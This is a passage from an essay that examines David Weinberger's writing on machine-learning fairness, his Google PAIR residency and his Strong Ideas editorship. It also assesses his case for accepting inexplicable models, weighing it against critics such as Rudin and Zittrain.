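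The table also contains facts that no real lender has. A lender finds out whether the people it approves repay, but never learns whether the people it denied would have. To check for equal opportunity or equal accuracy, it has to estimate this or use data in which the outcomes are already known, and old loan records mostly cover people whom earlier lenders approved. Demographic parity requires only counting, an advantage that the essay leaves out.

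### Does machine learning force the question?

Weinberger concluded, most clearly on Joho the Blog, that fairness has been useful as a moral idea partly because it is vague enough to leave room for intuition, and that machine learning will force people to be specific. He expected "a big mess," after which people would be better at being fair. He also concluded that no definition of fairness is right for every case and that people, not computers, have to choose among them.

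Weinberger returned to the subject in "Responsible by Design," in Google PAIR's *People + AI Research 2019 Symposium Reader*, where he wrote that machine learning requires "exquisite explicitness." In his example, the fictional Acme Mortgage Loans wants a model that finds the hundred best applicants, so it has to say what "best" means. It could mean the people most likely to repay, the most profitable mix of loans, or a less profitable but safer mix. Acme might also accept more risk on small loans to help poorer families buy their first homes. If it then finds that only a tenth of the loans go to women, it has to argue about fairness too.

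Under one definition at Acme, the percentage of false positives, people who get loans and do not repay them, should be the same for men and women. The definition doesn't specify the denominator. In the invented example, the defaulters whom the lender approved make up 6 per cent of male applicants and 17 per cent of female applicants, 9 and 24 per cent of the men and women approved, and 20 and 50 per cent of the men and women who would default. A reader can agree with the definition without noticing the choice, but a programmer has to pick a denominator. This is good evidence for Weinberger's view that people have to make decisions in code that they can avoid in prose.

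Still, "force" is too strong, because developers can measure a model's success by accuracy alone, and a lender that doesn't count its loans by gender never has to define fairness between men and women. The What-If Tool raises the question only for people who use it. The law raises it more reliably and also rules out some of the options. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, so a lender that required 60 per cent confidence for men and 30 per cent for women would probably be breaking it, even if its experts had recommended those thresholds.

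The group-unaware approach is also less simple than it looks. Weinberger points out in the 2019 essay that a model with no income data might still infer people's income from where they live, what groceries they buy and even their taste in music, and that designers may be unable to anticipate every such stand-in. Stand-ins might also reveal gender.

It also matters who chooses. In the 2018 essay, the lender picks the panel. By 2019, Weinberger argued that the people a system affects should help design it, because designers who guess at other people's interests will miss some and misjudge others. That is a better answer, though Acme would presumably still make the final decision.

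### Google's pay

Google makes money from machine learning and was paying Weinberger while he wrote about the subject, so it is reasonable to ask whether this affected his views. He wrote that the company expected him to be an independent voice, "an outsider on the inside." The fairness essay carries a note that he speaks for himself, and *AI Outside In* has a similar one. These notes are honest but are weak evidence of his independence, since Google chose him and ran the sites.

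Weinberger argued in *Wired* in January 2018 that society should not insist on explanations from machine learning models if that makes them work less well. Of his views, this one most obviously suits a company like Google, but he published it about five months before the residency began, so the salary cannot have given him the idea. He was already in touch with PAIR, however. His live blog of a talk by Jess Holbrook (2017) comes from a conference the group held at Google that September. Google may also have hired him partly because it liked his views.

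If the job influenced him, it may have been in his choice of subjects. "Playing with AI Fairness" asks how a lender should adjust its model. It says almost nothing about whether the lender should use one, or who gains if it does, beyond a sentence acknowledging that social context and later effects also matter. He goes a little further in the "Triangle of Error" post, warning that a model which directs police patrols could make residents feel targeted and turn them against the police. But he treats this as a reason to think harder about how many false alarms to accept. That emphasis is natural in posts meant to teach people how the technology works, though it also suits a company that builds it.

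The books he was editing for MIT Press over the same years are much less comfortable.

### Strong Ideas

Weinberger has edited Strong Ideas since 2017, and his 2026 profile at the Berkman Klein Center still lists him as its editor. The series publishes books for general readers about how technology is changing culture, business, science and everyday life. Its authors are asked for "provocative hypotheses." The title pages put "strong" in angle brackets, a programmers' joke that refers to the code for bold text on a Web page.

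The series is open access, so anyone can read the books online free. MIT Press (2023) counts it as the publisher's first hybrid series, because printed copies are also sold. The free editions appear on PubPub, an online publishing platform, and the MIT Libraries help to pay for them. The licence for one of the books, *Data Feminism*, allows anyone to copy and share it with credit, but not to sell it or distribute an altered version. In 2021 MIT Press launched Direct to Open, a broader programme for funding free scholarly books, which had spread the cost over 322 libraries within two years. Weinberger has served on the press's open-access advisory board since 2017, and in 2020 he joined the scientific committee of *AIB Studi*, an Italian open-access journal of library science.

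In the acknowledgements of *Data Feminism*, D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) thank Weinberger, their series editor, for soliciting the book, backing it from the start and reading several drafts of the proposal. Two other editors helped to shape the text. D'Ignazio and Klein also posted the manuscript online before publication, and dozens of people commented on it. Weinberger had complained in *Too Big to Know* that readers cannot reply in a printed book, and posting the manuscript gave them a way to do so.

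D'Ignazio and Klein ask who does data science, for whom, and in whose interests, questions that Weinberger's fairness essay mostly passed over. They begin with Christine Darden, a mathematician who joined NASA's Langley Research Center in 1967. Men with mathematics degrees became engineers and could be promoted, while women with the same degrees went to the computing pool and stayed there. When Darden asked the head of her division why, he told her that nobody had ever complained.

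Her case shows a limit of two of the five measures, equal opportunity and equal accuracy. A model trained on Langley's personnel records would have learned that women rarely become engineers. Both measures compare a model's decisions with what the records count as the right answer, so if the records come from discrimination, a model can pass both tests and still discriminate. Demographic parity would at least reveal the gap between men and women. Weinberger recognized the underlying problem in his 2019 essay, which warns that a model may learn from biased data that women are unlikely to be senior managers.

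Other books in the series criticise technology companies more directly. In *The Smart Enough City* (2019), Green attacks the idea that a city is for engineers to optimise. He describes governments and private companies watching public spaces to control how people behave, and police using algorithms to justify racist practices. He wants cities to use technology where it serves social reforms they have chosen for other reasons.

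Monea (2022), in *The Digital Closet*, argues that the algorithms companies use to filter out pornography increasingly remove gay, lesbian and transgender material too. According to George Mason University's *Faculty Spotlight*, his remedies range from cleaning up the data that train the filters to treating the internet and social media as public utilities, though he concedes that the second looks impossible for now. Google owns YouTube, so the proposal would affect the company that was paying Weinberger, the series editor, who joined its Moral Imagination group the year the book came out. Publishing the book shows that Weinberger was willing to give Google's critics a platform while he worked there, but not that he agreed with them or that his own essays were free of Google's influence.

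## Why he values machine learning models that people cannot explain

Weinberger was writing about knowledge without understanding years before Google hired him. "To Know, but Not Understand," the extract from *Too Big to Know* that *The Atlantic* published in January 2012, was about scientists with more data than any of them could take in. According to The Frailest Thing's *Knowing Without Understanding* (2012), a critical blog post, his point was that computers turn such data into working models but leave scientists without theories. That October, in *Understanding big data vs. theory*, Weinberger (2012) gave the example of aspirin, which people took for headaches long before anyone knew how it worked. He admitted that he still could not follow the explanation. He thought knowledge would get ahead of understanding and that people should not wait for understanding to catch up.

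In April 2017, *Wired* published Weinberger's article on machine learning, "Alien Knowledge." The teachers of a 2019 course assigned it and asked students when it might be acceptable to use an algorithm that gives good results but that nobody can interpret (H2O, *Internet & Society*, 2019).

A model can be useful even if nobody understands it. Weinberger gradually turned this practical point into a claim about the world. His 2019 book, *Everyday Chaos*, argues that AI lets people acknowledge "the chaotic unknowability of our everyday world," as he puts it in his metaLAB profile. His 2021 essay "Learn from Machine Learning," published online by Aeon as *Our world is a black box*, describes two ways to view inexplicability, his word for people's inability to explain a model's outputs in terms they understand. It could be a drawback people accept in return for useful predictions, or it could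 be "not a drawback but a truth." He clearly prefers the second view. *A Plea for Inexplicability* (Weinberger, 2023) goes further and calls inexplicability "a property of the universe."

### The argument

Weinberger (2018), in *The search for explanations*, tells of a friend he calls Tim, whose doctor found nothing much wrong at a check-up when Tim was 46. Three months later Tim had a serious heart attack. His cardiologist looked at the same data the doctor had seen and prescribed medicine. No one had predicted the heart attack from the data, but the data were good enough to explain it afterwards.

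In an essay for the collection *Being Human in 2035*, Weinberger (2025) describes researchers who ran retinal scans through an AI system in 2022. They found that it predicted heart attacks surprisingly well, often better than other tests. Nobody had specified what the system should look for, and he says people still don't know exactly why it works.

He uses cases like this to argue that machine learning models can predict better than rules people understand, by weighing huge numbers of particulars, his word for the specific details of individual cases. He thinks this works because particulars affect one another in more ways than any manageable set of rules can capture. He concludes that people's inability to explain a model reflects something true about the world.

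### Are opaque models more accurate?

Weather forecasting is a good example for his argument, and he uses it in "The Rise of Particulars" (2024). Forecasters used to rely on physics, applying its laws to measurements of pressure, wind and moisture. Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about four decades of past weather instead, and in 2023 it beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

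Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many of the decisions people most want explained, a model that people can read is about as accurate as one they can't. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she says this is often true when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as a criminal record. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can use more than a hundred facts about a person, and its maker keeps the workings secret. A list of three rules did about as well on records from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else.

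Rudin and Weinberger both distrust simplified accounts of complex models. An "explanation" of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and Rudin objects that the imitation may be wrong about how the original works. Rudin would stop using opaque models, at least for high-stakes decisions, while Weinberger would accept them without demanding an explanation.

In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold," but they warn that choosing a model people can understand can mean accepting a less accurate one, in medicine and elsewhere. How often this happens has to be checked for each task. That is compatible with Weinberger's view, because in 2023 he claimed only that "some useful models have at least some elements that are inexplicable." But if Rudin is right about courts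 and lenders, they often don't face the choice he describes between accuracy and explainability.

### What the models learn from

Weinberger uses handwriting to show how models draw on particulars. A programmer could define an 8 as a small circle on top of a larger one, but many people's eights don't look like that. A model that has learned from thousands of real eights can recognise the untidy ones too.

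He adds that such a model does generalise, because one that had only memorised its examples would fail on new handwriting. But people like general rules because they can understand them and apply them to new cases themselves, and they often can't do either with what a model has learned. In his 2024 essay he imagines a model that prices houses from the number of bedrooms, the quality of the schools, the distance to a cosy coffee shop, the number of colours on the walls and many other facts. The importance of each fact may depend on the others, so people can apply what the model has learned only by running it.

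Weinberger sometimes overstates how completely machine learning does without rules. In the Aeon essay he writes that developers produced the best Go player in history by giving it hundreds of thousands of boards and moves, without even telling it the rules. But DeepMind built the rules into AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules but no human games. A later program, MuZero, did learn without being given the rules, but it learned by playing against itself. GraphCast also depends partly on physics, because its training data came from a reconstruction of past weather that used a physical model to fill the gaps between measurements.

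### What prediction shows about the world

When people complain about a model that "we don't know how it works," Weinberger takes them to be admitting that it works. He infers that a model sometimes succeeds because it captures something true about the world that is too complex to explain. Even a coin dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa never falls exactly as the laws of physics predict from its height and weight, because passing pigeons stir the air and distant stars pull on it very slightly.

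This is the weakest step in the argument, because a complicated model can accurately predict something fairly simple. Ptolemy's astronomy used circles moving on other circles to predict the positions of the planets, and astronomers relied on it for about fourteen centuries. Kepler then made better predictions with ellipses, so the extra complexity had come from the model rather than the planets' motion. Rudin's work suggests that this is common, since many models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are simple. If three rules predict arrests as well as a model with a hundred factors, the larger model's complexity is poor evidence that crime is inexplicable.

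The predictions from retinal scans can be partly explained. In 2018 Google researchers reported that a similar model could estimate people's age from a retinal photograph to within about three years, as well as their blood pressure and whether they smoked. Doctors already use all three to judge the risk of a heart attack, which explains a good part of the prediction. But the model could also tell men from women very reliably, which eye doctors cannot do, and the researchers could not fully explain how.

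Sullivan (2022) argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that how much evidence should connect a model to the thing it predicts depends partly on values. A hospital should presumably want more evidence than a bookshop that recommends novels.

Weinberger anticipated some of this when he wrote in 2023 that a thing can be inexplicable only because nobody has found the explanation yet, and that a model's complexity only sometimes reflects the world's. The concession is sensible, but it means we can't tell from a model's success alone which kind of case we are looking at.

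Weinberger's own account of explanation creates a further difficulty for him. He says that explanations are tools, and that explicability is no more a property of the universe than edibility is. An explanation works for some person with some purpose, just as food is edible for some creature. By the same reasoning, inexplicability isn't a property of the universe either. He would do better to say that the world contains more than human beings can explain, which is easier to defend and still supports most of what he wants to argue.

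Weinberger wants from machine learning partly what he found in Heidegger as a student. In the 2023 essay he says that to explain something is to shine a light on it because of something we care about, which leaves the rest in shadow. That is close to the theme of his dissertation. He now thinks machine learning could teach the same lesson to people who will never read Heidegger, and loosen the Western assumption that the world exists for us to master. He calls this opinion "unsupported and irresponsible." One reason to doubt it is that companies can be as arrogant with a model they don't understand as with one they do.

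### Deciding what a system is for

Weinberger's policy proposal doesn't depend on this metaphysics. He made the proposal in January 2018 in "Optimization over Explanation," with a shorter version in *Wired* that the Berkman Klein Center lists as "Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency."

Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* describes the proposal that the public should decide what a system should optimise, meaning which results it should aim for and what it may sacrifice to get them, instead of asking why it made each mistake. For self-driving cars, people would have to choose between speed and safety, among other things. Laws or public pressure would set the goals, and companies would have to meet them. Regulators would not need to understand the inside of a neural network for any of this.

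RTInsights' *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut* reports a talk in which Weinberger imagined a driverless car that veers off course and kills its passenger. People would want an explanation, but there would be none. Under his proposal, regulators could still check whether the cars as a group were killing fewer people than the agreed limit. This is a reasonable way to regulate cars, but it offers very little to the passenger's family.

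Using a machine learning model that people cannot explain is somewhat like taking a pill without knowing how it works. In *Algorithmic fairness*, his rough notes on a panel at Harvard, Weinberger (2017) records the computer scientist Margo Seltzer asking whether anyone would take such a pill. Zittrain replied that people do so all the time. Cynthia Dwork, another computer scientist, added that they rely on testing, not transparency.

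By July 2019 Zittrain was more worried. In "The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking," an essay in *The New Yorker*, he called an answer without a reason "intellectual debt," because people get the benefit now and put off the work of understanding. He gave the example of drugs that work for unknown reasons. A few are manageable, but as their number grows, so does the number of combinations to test for bad interactions, many of which people could rule out in advance if they knew how the drugs worked. Zittrain expected machine learning to multiply such debts, with one system's unexplained output becoming another's input. Weinberger's argument that people can't wait for understanding is a fair defence of a single useful model, but it is less convincing for a large number of them, because public goals for each system would not show what happens when the systems interact.

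Checking results can also fail for a single model. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network. But a simpler model with readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same thing, and decided it was too dangerous to use on patients.

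The network would have passed any check against past records. Weinberger could reply that a trial on real patients might have exposed the problem, but reading the rule was quicker and put nobody at risk. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, reported with colleagues that a newer kind of readable model was about as accurate on pneumonia data as the best opaque ones.

Weinberger accepts that models need inspection. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* he supports research to make them more interpretable and mentions a way to test them without examining their inner workings. An investigator changes one fact about an applicant, such as gender, and sees whether the decision changes. This can reveal some kinds of bias. It can also show a rejected borrower what to do differently, although Dwork pointed out on the panel that this is not the same as learning why the lender said no.

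It is less clear who would choose the goals. On Joho the Blog, Weinberger published his notes on an April 2018 talk by Ben Green, who later wrote for his Strong Ideas series. Green said that a judge passing sentence weighs deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and the need to keep an offender off the streets. COMPAS predicts only reoffending, which pushes judges towards keeping offenders off the streets without any public debate about that goal. This supports Weinberger's demand that the public choose the goal. But when he asked whether courts should avoid such tools altogether, Green answered, "Roughly, yes." *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that using machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures is presumptively illegitimate. Weinberger's proposal is better if the public can also decide not to use a system.

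### What interpretability research could change

Weinberger expected interpretability research to make progress but thought it might not be enough as models grew more complex. Researchers have found that some neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, respond mainly to one recognisable thing, such as curves in a picture, while others seem to respond to several unrelated things. How much researchers can learn by studying neurons one by one depends on how many respond mainly to one thing.

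If most parts of a model make sense on their own, they are less mysterious than they look. Weinberger's argument would still mostly hold, because it concerns the interaction of many parts, not whether each one makes sense. Everybody understands what a bedroom or a coffee shop is, but someone who asks why Weinberger's imaginary model priced a house at $412,000 could still get a list of hundreds of small adjustments, each depending on the others. The list might be complete and correct without giving a reason that a person could keep in mind.

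Researchers can investigate how often this happens. If a few neurons with functions people can understand account for most of an output, the output has a short explanation, even if the model seemed inexplicable. Understanding individual neurons could also help when no short explanation exists. In a pneumonia model with readable neurons, for instance, an engineer might find one that treats asthma as protective and remove the error without being able to explain any patient's score. That would weaken the case for relying on results alone.

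### Ethics, danger and *Beautiful Particulars*

In "The Rise of Particulars," Weinberger connects machine learning with the ethics of care, a feminist tradition that starts from relationships, such as a mother's with her child, instead of universal principles. In his example, five old friends are splitting a restaurant bill. Equal shares seem fair at first, but the caring thing to do changes with each new detail: one friend is short of money, another is a billionaire, the poorer friend is proud, and the poorer friend also ordered the truffles and the 1961 Bordeaux.

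It is a good example of moral judgement, but its connection with AI is loose. The friends notice details because they care about one another, while a model uses details to improve its predictions. Weinberger himself says that machine learning does not care about anything, and he claims only that its success may make people respect particulars more. His May 2019 KMWorld column, *Rewriting the world*, suggests that people hardly needed the technology for this, since he finds the same attention to detail in *Hamlet* and *Pride and Prejudice*.

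His more recent writing is about talking with AI. In *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues*, published in KMWorld in March 2026, he imagined a family planning a trip to Mexico City. The AI suggests sights, the parents mention that one child hates crowds and another likes science fiction, and with each exchange they get clearer about what would make the trip a success. In 2018 he wanted people to settle a system's goals and then check its results, but this family discovers its goals during the conversation. That approach suits planning a holiday much better than deciding a prison sentence. He still considers it immensely valuable for a specialist to check an AI's medical diagnoses.

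Weinberger also writes about AI's dangers, chiefly bias, falsehood and the power of the companies that build it. The summaries of his columns in KMWorld's *Biographical Information* include a 2022 warning that the most powerful machine learning can require the resources of wealthy organisations, whose motives are usually mixed at best. In 2023 he called chatbots "the most unabashed and charming liars the world has ever seen." In 2024 he proposed calling all chatbot output a hallucination, whether true or false, and admitted that he had not foreseen the Web's dark side because of "an optimism born of privilege." In the 2025 essay he says he agrees with much of the negative commentary on AI but has chosen to write about its positive possibilities. He takes no position in these remarks on whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

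According to the publisher's description, his new book, *Beautiful Particulars*, is about how the idea of AI, more than its use, is changing what people think about morality, free will, creativity, causality, knowledge and reality. Its questions include why an image generator gives ancient Aztec warriors broad smiles in a "selfie" when it also has evidence that they would not have smiled that way, and whether an AI that was conscious but had no body could make good moral decisions. The publisher describes the book's perspective as "hopeful".
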